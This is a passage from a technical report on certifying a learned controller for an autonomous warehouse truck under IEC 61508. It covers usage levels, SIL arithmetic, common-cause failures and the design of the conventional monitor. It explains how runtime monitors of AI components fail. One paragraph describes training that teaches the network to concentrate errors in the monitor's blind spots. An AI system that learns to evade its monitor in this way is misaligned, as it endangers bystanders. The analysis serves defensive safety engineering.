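But a gap in the table does not make a learned component acceptable. The objection to AI that corrects faults is that nobody can predict what it will do, and this applies at least as strongly to a network that makes a decision in every control cycle. The rest of Part 3 also applies. Lundteigen points to four properties that safety software should have under Part 3 and that a learned component can hardly show: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. An assessor could reject a learned detector for lacking any of these, without citing the entry on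 AI.

The step from errors to a failure allowance is even weaker. A detector's misses recur whenever the same scene does, so they are closest to systematic failures, like the speed network's bad commands. IEC's 2025 draft still states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified".

A defender could answer that "in general" leaves room for particular cases, which works as long as the scenes the truck encounters have the same statistical distribution as the test scenes. Braband and Schäbe themselves insist on this condition, requiring training in an environment typical of later use, including its changes. They also suggest that safety rules may have to restrict where the system operates. On the truck's site, such rules would have to cover changes as small as a new staff uniform.

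The approach also requires many tests. The truck's whole filter is allowed to fail in one critical event in 1,000. If the learned detector is allotted half of that allowance, it may miss one person in 2,000, and a conventional test at the 5% level takes about 6,000 encounters without a miss. Braband and Schäbe's method counts statistical doubt against the same allowance. Splitting it evenly leaves one in 4,000 for misses and one in 4,000 for the chance of a false pass, which raises the number of encounters to about 33,000 (ln 4,000 × 4,000).

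Gathering evidence from service experience is no quicker. Braband and Schäbe give 3 million failure-free hours as the minimum for SIL 1, which would take one truck more than 340 years, or a fleet of 100 about three and a half years if the network stayed unchanged throughout. They consider such totals hard to reach in practice and prefer to analyse the model itself. Their worked analysis sorts objects by a single measurement whose distribution they assume is known. They leave the same task with two measurements and an unknown distribution as an open research problem, while a network that classifies camera images has to handle hundreds of thousands of pixel measurements.

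The argument removes one objection to a learned component in a safety function, but the developer still needs a positive case for using one. For a detector at SIL 2 or above, it would be sensible to put the reasoning to the assessor before collecting any data. Braband and Schäbe also suggest avoiding the problem by using a simple conventional system with the necessary SIL to check every dangerous decision and block the harmful ones. On the truck, this system is the conventional monitor with its own scanner.

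### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 makes finer distinctions than the single 2010 entry. It classifies how a project uses AI and, separately, how well existing methods can assure the technology. ISO/IEC present the usage levels as an example of a classification. This report added the truck examples in the table.

| Usage level | Definition | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI runs in the safety-related system, and the function can make decisions automatically with it | A learned person detector that triggers braking, or a learned monitor |
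| A2 | AI runs in the safety-related system, but the function cannot make decisions automatically with it | A network that tells maintenance staff when the scanner window is dirty |
| B1 | Developers use AI only during development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI coding assistant that writes the monitor's braking program |
| B2 | Developers use AI only during development, and the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | An AI coding assistant that writes a diagnostic display |
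| C | AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The network that sets the truck's speed |
| D | AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A network on a separate computer that schedules battery charging |

The speed network belongs at level C because its mistakes create demands, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate as its example of an indirect effect. If retraining raised the rate of hazardous commands from one every 10 hours to one every hour, the truck's demands would rise from about four a year to about 44. The monitor's limits on what the network can do would be a reasonable argument for level D only if the safety case holds at any demand rate and doesn't rely on an estimate of how often the network errs.

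According to a note in TR 5469, the evaluation of a diagnostic use can change with the importance of the diagnosis. If the dirt-detecting network is the only means of discovering that dirt has blocked the scanner, the safety function depends on the network, even though the network does not control the brakes.

The technology classes have the following definitions:

- **Class I**: developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
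- **Class II**: existing standards do not fully suffice, but developers can identify additional methods that give the technology the properties it needs.
- **Class III**: existing standards do not suffice, and nobody can identify additional methods that would.

Learned components can fall into different classes. According to TR 5469, compatibility with functional safety is easier to show if a known scientific relationship connects the inputs with the output. A fitted curve that predicts the truck's stopping distance from its load and speed could be class I, because engineers can check it against mechanics. No comparable theory describes what a person looks like to a camera, so a neural person detector is class II at best. It falls into class III if the developer can't name methods that would make up for the missing specification.

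For a class II component at level A1, the developer must choose the properties that matter, such as robustness to changes in lighting, set acceptance criteria for them, and find methods that show the component meets those criteria. TR 5469 has an annex on applying Part 3 of IEC 61508 to AI technology and another that relates the software safety lifecycle to the AI lifecycle. In its introduction, TR 5469 cautions against learning in service, because the function drifts from the behaviour that engineers tested. A detector inside the safety function should therefore stay fixed between approved releases. The speed network outside the safety function can change more freely, provided the developer tracks the demand rate.

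### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 will adopt the technology classes, but its 2025 drafts differ on what the edition covers. IEC's draft of Part 1 adds TS 22440 for class II and excludes class III software, although a note allows the SIL concept to apply to the hardware that runs it.

The corresponding line in the IEC draft of Part 3 lists classes I, II and III together and sets no condition about TS 22440, though a note refers readers to it for details. This is probably a drafting error, because read literally, the line would bring class III software under a standard that by definition cannot assure it. The drafts of Parts 1 and 3 also give different clause numbers for the definitions, and the number that Part 1 gives for class III belongs to an unrelated definition in the draft of Part 4. Part 1 contains the general requirements for the whole series, so its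 narrower scope is safer to plan by.

The final wording may settle the matter. IEC's summary of the final draft of Part 1 lists a clarification on artificial intelligence among the changes, but does not include the line in the scope about the classes. IEC's summary of the final Part 3 does not mention the classes. It does mention guidance on "data driven systems". In the 2025 draft, that guidance concerned conventional systems that engineers configure with application data (such as a table of speed limits for each aisle), not machine learning.

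TS 22440 was also unfinished at the last available listings. The German standards catalogue lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project begun in February 2025, with no publication date. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. If the third edition of IEC 61508 is published in early 2027 as expected, the route for class II may depend for a while on an unpublished document.

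TS 22440 will matter for all three arrangements on the truck. Its scope covers conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, AI within a safety function, and AI that helps to design, develop or verify a safety function. A project that keeps its network outside the safety function can proceed now under the 2010 edition and compare its design with TS 22440 later. A project that needs a learned detector has to build its case from the 2010 text and TR 5469, and may have to revise that case later.

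### When the monitor relies on the controller's perception

A common mistake is to label the learned controller "not safety-related" and then let the monitor use its perception. This is tempting because the truck's network already calculates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images, often more precisely than a cheap scanner. The designers feed this distance to the monitor, whose program is conventional, short and thoroughly verified. The block diagram still shows the network and the safety function as separate, even though the monitor now depends on the network's output.

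Suppose someone is crouching 5 metres ahead and the network fails to detect them. It reports 20 metres of clear floor and commands 6 m/s. The monitor calculates that the truck needs 3.6 metres to stop, compares this with the reported 20 metres and passes the command. The truck hits the person even though the monitor's program worked correctly.

The label was wrong under IEC 61508 from the start. Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?*, another page with text from IEC, defines a safety-related system as everything necessary to carry out the safety function, including hardware, software and people. The monitor cannot work without a distance, so the perception network that supplies it is part of the safety function at usage level A1. The network therefore needs the evidence required at that level, and the control system no longer meets the condition that it be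 separate and independent.

A low average error rate isn't enough to make the design safe. The network might miss only one person in 1,000, which equals the failure rate allowed for the whole filter. That average covers all encounters, but the monitor has to act mainly when the network has commanded too high a speed, often because it missed the person. In those cases the monitor receives the same wrong distance, so it could fail on nearly every demand even though both components perform very well in separate tests.

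The monitor can also depend on a learned component in less obvious ways than through a shared distance. It might take the truck's speed from a learned estimator, or choose its braking figure according to whether the network has classified the load as light or heavy. Designers can look for these dependences by listing every signal the monitor receives from a learned component, apart from the command it is checking, and replacing each with the most misleading value it could have. If the truck still stops in time, the learned components are outside the safety function; otherwise, at least one of them is part of it.

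The cleanest remedy is to give the monitor its own scanner and accept the extra stops for pallets. The designers can still use the learned detector if it can only make the monitor more cautious. For example, the monitor can use the smaller of the distances measured by the scanner and the detector. If the detector misses someone, the scanner's distance still applies, so the proof that the truck can stop relies on the scanner alone. The detector then provides additional risk reduction at usage level C, and the designers claim no credit for it in the safety case. A false detection can still cause hard braking, which puts the load at risk.

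This works only if the scanner can detect everyone the safety function has to protect. Many scanners sweep a single horizontal plane near the floor, and someone leaning out from a raised platform may be above it. If the hazard analysis includes that person and only the camera can detect them, the developer has to either assure the learned detector as part of the safety function or keep people off the platform while the truck is running.

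## Setting the monitor's integrity level and its independence from the learned controller

With the network outside the safety function, the designers have to decide how reliable the chain of scanner, monitor, switch, backup controller and brakes must be. Ladkin (2008) points out in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* that the standard requires analysts to determine the necessary risk reduction separately for each hazardous event.

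### From a tolerable collision rate to a SIL

The truck figures here are illustrative and replace those used earlier for the risk formula. Suppose the site tolerates 5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions with a person per hour of driving. If the safety function fails when the truck needs to stop, the truck hits whatever is ahead, which is a person in 10% of cases and a pallet or rack in the rest. The safety function may therefore fail dangerously at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ / 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band.

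IEC 61508 does not give a number for tolerable risk. It defines tolerable risk in terms of "the current values of society", and Ladkin objects that this leaves open who decides and how. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, but people kept driving, so those roads would count as safe under this definition.

Aviation has a more concrete method. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) repeats an explanation of the aircraft limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 10⁷ hours in its lifetime. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and none should occur in that time, each condition is allowed a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

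A fleet of 100 trucks, each driving 5,000 hours a year for 20 years, also accumulates 10⁷ hours. At 5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour, the operator should expect 0.5 collisions on average, with a 39% chance of at least one. An operator who finds this too high could ask for a rate ten times lower, which would move the safety function to SIL 3.

In Britain, meeting the tolerable figure may not be enough, because English law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. According to Ladkin, HSE often uses IEC 61508 as its reference when judging whether a company has done so. If a second scanner would cost little and prevent some collisions, the company may have to fit one even though the first already achieves SIL 2.

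The 10% also needs a justification, because it is valid for a broken monitor only if the first failed stop reveals the fault, for example because the truck hits a rack and staff take it out of service. If staff return the truck to service without repairing the monitor, every later stop will fail too, until the truck hits someone. The limit on dangerous failures would then be close to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the SIL 3 range.

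### How often the monitor may miss

Suppose that, under its network's control, the truck would hit something once in every 100 hours if the safety function did not stop it. That makes 50 demands on the safety function in a 5,000-hour year, so it operates in high-demand mode. Dividing the permitted failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour by the demand rate of 0.01 per hour gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the safety function may miss at most one demand in 20,000, whatever the reason.

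The SIL does not show this second figure. A better network might need rescuing only once in two years, or once in 10,000 hours, which is low-demand operation. The permitted probability of failure on demand is then 5 × 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻³, or one failed rescue in 200, which is also SIL 2.

| | Rescue once in 100 hours | Rescue once in 10 hours | Rescue once in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
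| Demands per year | 50 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Mode | High demand | High demand | Low demand |
| Limit that sets the SIL | 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour | 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour | 5 × 10⁻³ probability of failure on demand |
| SIL | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rescues the safety function may miss | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200 |

If a buyer moves a SIL 2 monitor from the truck in the last column to the truck in the first, the monitor could therefore miss 100 times as many rescues as is acceptable.

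Some analysts count a demand only when a person is in the path. That gives five demands a year for the first truck, which is still high-demand operation, and the permitted miss rate stays at one in 20,000. The monitor then has to achieve that rate for people alone. A monitor that detects every rack but misses one person in 1,000 would have an average miss rate of one in 10,000 across racks and people, but the truck would hit people at 20 times the tolerable rate.

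The middle column shows what can happen after the warehouse changes or the developer retrains the network. Demands on the monitor rise tenfold, so the permitted miss rate falls tenfold. If the monitor still misses one rescue in 20,000, collisions rise to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the tolerable rate. Checking the certificates would not reveal the problem, because the monitor's SIL is unchanged and no component has deteriorated.

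The demand rate is therefore a development assumption, like the braking force, and the safety requirements specification should state both the rate and the highest value for which the calculation is valid. Engineers have always had to estimate demand rates, but demands on a process plant's shutdown system come mostly from pumps, valves and operators with a long record. The truck's hazard analysis usually comes before the network has been trained, and a single software release can suddenly change the demand rate.

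Designers could try to avoid the problem by assuming that the network never slows down. If the truck approaches an obstacle 20 times an hour, the permitted miss rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 20, or one in 40 million. No practical test could demonstrate a rate that low, and demonstrating even one in 20,000 takes a great many trials. The designers can either claim a limited demand rate and keep checking it, or find grounds for believing that the monitor never misses.

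The demand rate also affects how much credit the designers can take for the monitor's self-tests. For high-demand equipment without redundancy, Part 2 of the 2010 edition allows credit if the equipment detects the fault and reaches a safe state within the process safety time, or if the self-test runs at least 100 times as often as demands occur. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, defines process safety time as the time between a failure in the machine or its control system and the hazardous event if no safety function acts. For the truck, this may be a second or less. An hourly test of the brake relay just meets the second condition if demands occur once in 100 hours, but if they occur once in 10 hours, the test would have to run every six minutes.

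### Misses without a hardware fault

Suppose the manufacturers' data for the scanner, computer, relay and brakes add up to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a fifth of the allowance. Suppose also that the monitor treats every obstacle as stationary, and that in one rescue in 1,000 someone is walking towards the truck fast enough for it to hit them. In those cases the monitor brakes too late, even though every component is working.

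These misses occur 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ times per hour. All of them involve a person, so the 10% does not apply, and the truck hits people at 200 times the tolerable rate. A more reliable relay or a second identical monitor would not prevent these misses. The manufacturers' failure rates measure how often parts stop doing what their designers intended, so they don't cover a situation that the designers left out.

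Littlewood and Rushby describe a monitor of this kind on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. It treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as evidence of a data bus failure. But the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby call the monitor's action "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect" because it did what its designers had specified.

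IEC 61508 deals with such mistakes through systematic capability, but the evidence it expects at SIL 2 is modest. An informative annex to Part 3 sets out three grades of rigour for evidence. The lowest includes black-box testing based on judgement and field trials, the middle one requires objective acceptance criteria, and the highest includes formal proof. According to the 61508 Association, the annex recommends the lowest grade as the minimum for SIL 1 and 2. A team could follow that recommendation and still not know whether its monitor misses one rescue in 20,000 or one in 200.

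### Common causes

The worst causes of failure are those that affect both the network and the monitor. Suppose dirt on the window of a camera they share causes 1% of the cases that need a rescue. The monitor will miss those cases, and 1% is 200 times the allowance. Even if the monitor is otherwise faultless, it stays within the allowance only if no more than one case in 20,000 has a cause that also defeats the monitor.

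| Shared by network and monitor | How one cause can defeat both | Measure on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt or glare hides a person from both | A separate scanner for the monitor |
| Computer | The computer freezes while the motor keeps following the last speed command | A separate computer, and brakes that apply when the monitor's signal stops |
| Power supply | A brief voltage dip corrupts both programs | A separate, supervised supply |
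| Training data | The driving records used to train the network also set the monitor's braking figure, and contain no wet floors | Brake tests carried out specifically for the monitor |
| Designers | The team assumes in both specifications that nobody walks in the aisles at night | A different person to specify the monitor, working from the hazard analysis |

Some shared causes are harmless. If the truck's brakes need power to stay off, a complete loss of power stops the truck, so the designers can concentrate on partial failures such as the voltage dip. Others are easy to overlook because they come from design decisions rather than parts. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, recommends that reports on runtime assurance state its sensor dependencies, maximum latency and authority over the controls. Such a list would reveal the shared camera but probably not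 the shared assumption about night shifts.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a problem of the second kind. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge even though it could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel level and generated a warning, but the warning computer ignored this unit unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers' flawed definition of a healthy computer disabled both the control function and the warning.

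Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers had added the rule to prevent false alarms. A truck manufacturer troubled by unnecessary stops might similarly set the switch to ignore the monitor while the network's confidence score is high. But that score can be highest when the network has missed someone completely, so this rule would disable the monitor when it is needed.

For hardware, engineers quantify shared causes of failure with the beta factor, the fraction of one channel's dangerous failures that disable the other channel at the same time. Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) gives a method for estimating this factor in an annex on hardware-related common-cause failures.

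Suppose one scanner fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is four times the allowance for the whole safety function. The designers fit two, either of which can stop the truck, and staff test both every 5,000 hours. If the scanners failed independently, the truck would lose both about (2 × 10⁻⁶)² × 5,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. With a beta factor of 5%, shared causes such as vibration or condensation disable both 0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ times per hour. The total is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the second scanner reduces the failure rate by a factor of 17 instead of 100. A third scanner would help little, because shared causes account for most of the remaining failure rate.

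The beta factor does not help estimate how often the network and monitor fail together, because it scales a hardware failure rate and most of the network's errors do not come from hardware. For these errors, designers need an analysis of causes, which the third edition will make more formal. The draft of Part 2, IEC (2025), contains a binding annex on common-cause failure analysis, with headings on failure propagation, architecture and common-cause initiators. IEC's summary of the final draft, IEC (2026), lists these requirements as new.

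IEC 61508 also sets a minimum independence for the people who assess the work. According to The 61508 Association, SIL 2 requires an independent person or, for novel or complex designs, an independent department. A truck driven by a neural network is novel enough to require the department. Independent assessment catches some shared assumptions, but an assessor who starts from the developers' hazard analysis may inherit its gaps.

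### Diverse monitors on one computer or two

Part 3 of the 2010 edition includes diverse monitors among its software architecture techniques and distinguishes between two arrangements. Its ratings are:

| Arrangement | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and monitored function on the same computer, with independence between them | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | No recommendation |
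| Monitor on a separate computer | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

Risknowlogy offers the option of running the monitor on the same computer as the learned controller for SIL 2 to 4, which is more permissive than the standard at SIL 4. For the truck at SIL 2, sharing a computer and using separate ones have the same rating, so the choice depends on how much work it takes to show independence on one computer.

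Part 3 rates these techniques for software that is itself safety-related. The truck's network is outside the safety function, so the monitor is the safety program, not a supplement to one, and the team has to apply the rest of Part 3 to it. Marking diverse monitors as done on a compliance checklist would cover very little of what Part 3 requires.

In Risknowlogy's design for one computer, the monitor controls a gate that opens only when a command passes the monitor's checks, and then for just one cycle. Data flow only from controller to monitor, each message carries a sequence number and a checksum, and the monitor has its own clock. Only the monitor can reset the watchdog, a timer that shuts the system down if nothing resets it in time, so the machine also stops if the monitor crashes.

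Risknowlogy warns that shared libraries and global variables can undo this independence unnoticed, and that a monitor which reimplements the control law loses the benefit of being simple. This is a reason not to reduce the truck's false stops by adding route planning or object recognition to its monitor.

The page's sample code for a chemical dosing pump shows how easily even a short monitor goes wrong. One check forces the pump off if the controller commands a positive flow while the measured flow is zero. A pump at rest has zero flow, so the monitor rejects the first command to start it and the pump never runs. That fault is safe, but a second one may not be. The controller publishes its command, immediately checks whether the gate is open and then drives the pump itself, so the monitor may have opened the gate for the previous command. On the truck, this could let through a command for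 6 m/s after the monitor had approved 1 m/s. The design would be safer if the monitor forwarded the exact value it had checked.

The process industry separates everyday control from safety systems to varying degrees. In slides on combined systems, The 61508 Association (2023) describes a range from air-gapped designs, which have no connection between the two, to common designs, which run both in one logic unit. Older plants typically used air gaps, and integrated systems have become more widespread, but common designs are still few. Even common designs keep separate inputs and outputs and, depending on the product, may also have separate, diverse processors and separate safety communications. A truck that runs its monitor as another task on the learned controller's processor would have less separation than these designs.

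### Non-interference on a shared computer

If safety and non-safety software share a computer, Part 3 requires the team to treat all of it as safety-related unless adequate design measures prevent failures in the non-safety part from harming the safety functions. Without such measures, the truck's network, its numerical libraries and the graphics driver would all have to meet the SIL 2 requirements. Hardly any of this software could, so the case for a shared computer depends on showing non-interference.

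An informative annex to Part 3 gives guidance on this. Spatial independence means that one program can't change another's data. Hardware memory protection can enforce it by blocking the network from writing to the memory that holds the monitor's distance reading. Temporal independence means that one program can't make another run late by using too much processor time or holding a shared resource. Designers can achieve it with a fixed schedule that reserves time for the monitor in every cycle. The contents list of IEC's 2025 draft also includes an analysis of causal factors, requirements for supporting software such as the operating system, and programming language aspects.

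Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems*, a trade article on road vehicles, mentions two other ways programs can interfere with each other: deadlock, in which two cooperating programs wait for each other forever, and "babbling", in which one program floods another with messages. It concludes that no single form of isolation is enough.

For a neural network, independence in timing is harder to show than independence of data. The network moves large amounts of data through the memory that all programs share, so it can slow the monitor even if it never accesses the monitor's data or uses its reserved processor time. At 6 m/s, a delay of 50 milliseconds adds 0.3 metres to the stopping distance. The designers need a measured or calculated upper limit on this delay with the network at full load. A hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated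 virtual machines, can help, but it then becomes supporting software that needs its own evidence.

Running the monitor on a separate computer removes most of these problems but adds the cost of a second controller. The designers still have to examine the connection between the two computers and the switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Simplex designs in which the decision logic takes inputs from all the other components, including the unverified controller. If the truck's switch waits for a valid message from the network before it acts, it could fail to brake when the network stops sending, so it should brake whenever a message is late.

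### When failure probabilities can be multiplied

If the network needs rescuing once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one test scene in 20,000, multiplying the two rates gives one unprotected failure in 2 million hours. This is correct only if the monitor's miss rate is one in 20,000 when the network needs rescuing. A miss rate measured on ordinary scenes may be much too low.

Researchers studying software with two independently developed versions found the same problem decades ago. Some demands are harder than others, so when one version fails, the demand is probably a hard one and the other version is more likely to fail too. If each version fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair will usually fail more often than once in a million. The pair's probability of failure is the product of the two versions' probabilities plus the covariance of their difficulty, which measures how far the same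 demands are hard for both. Engineers rarely know this covariance.

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplication is valid. Their work started with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which can shut down the reactor through either of two channels. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was free of faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

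They call such a channel possibly perfect. Perfect here means that it will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it runs. The channel may not be perfect, so assessors give a probability that it is not. If the complex channel A fails on a demand with probability p_A, and the simple channel B is imperfect with probability p_B, then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

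The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would have acted. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which allows for the worst possible dependence between them. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault does not depend on which demand comes next, so knowing that it contains one gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

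But assessors don't know p_A and p_B, and their estimates of the two may depend on each other. If A fails in a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby account for such doubts with a separate term C, the probability of a fault common to both, and the limit becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B. With 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving either channel can at best halve this figure, because C remains.

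Another approach, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which doesn't assume that the estimates are independent. Assessors who are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the work to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have faults but fails so rarely that it will probably never do so in service.

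The truck has one channel that drives and another that watches it, and Littlewood and Rushby treat this case separately. For a monitored system, the limit is a rate:

rate of undetected dangerous failures ≤ M + F_A × P_B

F_A is the failure rate of the operating channel, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from mechanisms that the channel and monitor share, such as a sensor. They add that aircraft guidelines already accept a similar trade: if the monitor is developed to level A, the strictest, the main channel need only be developed to level C.

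### Applying the result to the truck

For the truck, F_A is 0.01 per hour, the rate at which the network needs rescuing. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ as credible for a well-verified channel's probability of imperfection. With 10⁻³, the limit is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, 20 times the allowance for SIL 2. Even with 10⁻⁴, it is 10⁻⁶, twice the allowance, before adding anything for shared mechanisms. The formula works best with a highly reliable main channel, which the truck's network is not. To meet the allowance with a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³, the network would have to run 2,000 hours between rescues.

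The limit is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every rescue, and a monitor that faulty would fail its first few tests. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would miss no more than one rescue in 100, the estimate falls to 0.01 × 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the allowance. But the earlier difficulty remains, because the one-in-100 rate has to hold in the situations where the network makes mistakes. A single miss caused by a design fault also disproves the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then have the developer replace the channel entirely.

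A conventional monitor that compares the clear distance with the stopping distance is simple enough for its program to be possibly perfect. This cannot be assumed of a learned monitor, because its developers expect errors and report an error rate. The controller and monitor are then both fallible, so the probability that they fail together must again include the covariance term. The same applies to a conventional monitor that gets its distances from a learned detector.

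The claim of perfection also doesn't cover the condition that the monitor checks. Littlewood and Rushby argue that calling such a condition perfect makes no sense, because it is a model of the outside world that is more accurate in some cases than in others. A faultless program can still brake too late on a wet floor or when someone is walking towards the truck. The designers have to estimate how often this happens during rescues, and all such cases together must stay below one rescue in 20,000. This requirement is stricter than the one for the program, and a proof about the code does not help to meet it.

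Littlewood and Rushby therefore advise taking the monitored condition from the safety case instead of the main channel's software requirements. For the A340, they would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier than a low level in the tanks that feed the engines. For the truck, the corresponding condition is that it can stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle. This check is harder to write than one that the network keeps to each aisle's speed limit, but a truck can hit someone even when it is within the limit.

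False stops need a separate calculation because the monitor introduces a kind of failure that the truck did not have before. If a false stop only delays the truck by a few seconds, a modest probability of imperfection is acceptable. If it can throw a load onto a bystander, Littlewood and Rushby's example values suggest a probability of imperfection as low as 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻³ if testing has also shown that false stops are rare.

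The way developers measure and train the network can undermine the independence of the two estimates. If they estimate F_A by counting the monitor's interventions, they leave out every case in which the monitor should have intervened but didn't, so a monitor with a blind spot makes the network look better than it is. They need another source for at least part of the count, such as recordings from a reference sensor that someone reviews afterwards.

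Training with the monitor switched on is riskier. Developers may penalise the network each time the monitor intervenes, to teach the network to drive without being stopped. In the monitor's blind spots, the network receives no penalty for driving fast but still earns any reward for quick deliveries. Training can then concentrate the network's remaining errors in the scenes that the monitor cannot recognise. Basing penalties on a separate source, such as the true positions of people in a simulator, avoids this. With that precaution, a new version of the network changes F_A but leaves the evidence for the monitor's program intact.

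## Choosing the switching point and designing the backup controller

The monitor has to brake early enough to prevent a collision, but not so early that it keeps stopping the truck unnecessarily. The designers therefore need a condition that marks the last moment at which the backup controller can still prevent a collision. Hess and colleagues derive such a condition for a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², the same figures as for the truck.

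### From a requirement to a safe set

The truck must stop before reaching a person. So that a program can check this requirement, the designers first choose the quantities that describe the situation. Here, the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v are enough. A pair of values for d and v is a state of the system. The harmful states are those with d below zero, where the truck has hit the obstacle.

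Staying out of the harmful states at this moment is not enough. At 3 metres and 6 m/s the truck has not touched anything, but it needs 3.6 metres to stop, so no command can prevent the collision. Hess and colleagues call such states potential collision states and exclude them as well. The safe states remain, and for the truck they satisfy

d ≥ v² / (2b)

where b is the deceleration that the brakes deliver.

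A safe set is any subset of the safe states that is robustly invariant, meaning that once the system is in the set, the backup controller can keep it there indefinitely under any disturbance within the limits the designers assumed. Suppose they expect the brakes to deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², depending on the load and the tyres. The truck must then be able to stop with only 4 m/s², which increases the distance it needs at full speed from 3.6 to 4.5 metres. The guarantee no longer holds if the brakes deliver less than 4 m/s².

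Engineers don't have to simulate every possible future to show that a set is invariant. According to a theorem that Nagumo published in 1942, they only have to examine its boundary. They describe the set by a function h of the state x that is positive inside the set and zero on the boundary. The set is invariant if

ḣ(x) = ∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

Here f(x) is the rate at which the state changes under the backup controller, and ḣ is the resulting rate of change of h. In words, a system on the boundary must move inwards or along the boundary.

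For the truck, h = d − v²/(2b), which is the distance that would be left after a full stop. While the truck brakes at b, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance both shrink by v metres per second, so ḣ = −v + v = 0 and Nagumo's condition holds with no margin. A truck that starts braking on the boundary stays on it until it stops right in front of the obstacle.

### Allowing for delay

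In the example of Hess and colleagues, the vehicle starts 8 metres from the obstacle and its controller never brakes. An ideal switch acts when the vehicle is 3.6 metres from the obstacle.

A real switch needs time. The scanner has to complete a scan, the monitor has to compute, and the brakes have to take hold. Suppose this takes 0.1 seconds in total, and the learned controller accelerates at 5 m/s² until the brakes act:

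- The truck reaches 6 + 5 × 0.1 = 6.5 m/s.
- It covers 6 × 0.1 + ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 0.625 metres in that time.
- It then needs 6.5² / (2 × 5) = 4.225 metres to stop.

The monitor must therefore act at 4.85 metres. In general, with a delay τ and a possible acceleration a, the switching distance is

D = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b)

The truck's top speed of 6 m/s shortens this distance only if something other than the network enforces it. With an independent speed limiter, the truck could not accelerate during the delay, and 4.2 metres would be enough. Without one, every further 10 milliseconds of delay adds about 13 centimetres, roughly twice what it would add at constant speed.

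The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. The truck takes 0.1 + 6.5/5 = 1.4 seconds to stop after the monitor's decision. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 2.24 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to act at about 7.1 metres. The scanner's measurement error has to be added to this distance.

IEC 61508 addresses the same problem with the process safety time. If the network fails to brake at 8 metres and holds 6 m/s, the truck hits the obstacle after 1.33 seconds, which is the process safety time. To prevent the collision, the brakes must take hold within 0.73 seconds. If they took hold after 1 second, they would still act within the process safety time, but the truck would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. If the network accelerates instead, the collision comes after 0.95 seconds and the brakes must take hold within 0.32 seconds. The safety requirements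 specification should therefore define standstill as the state to reach in time and give the longest permitted delay before braking starts.

### Hard switching

The simplest intervention follows directly from the safe set:

command = backup command if the state is on the boundary (h = 0), learned command otherwise

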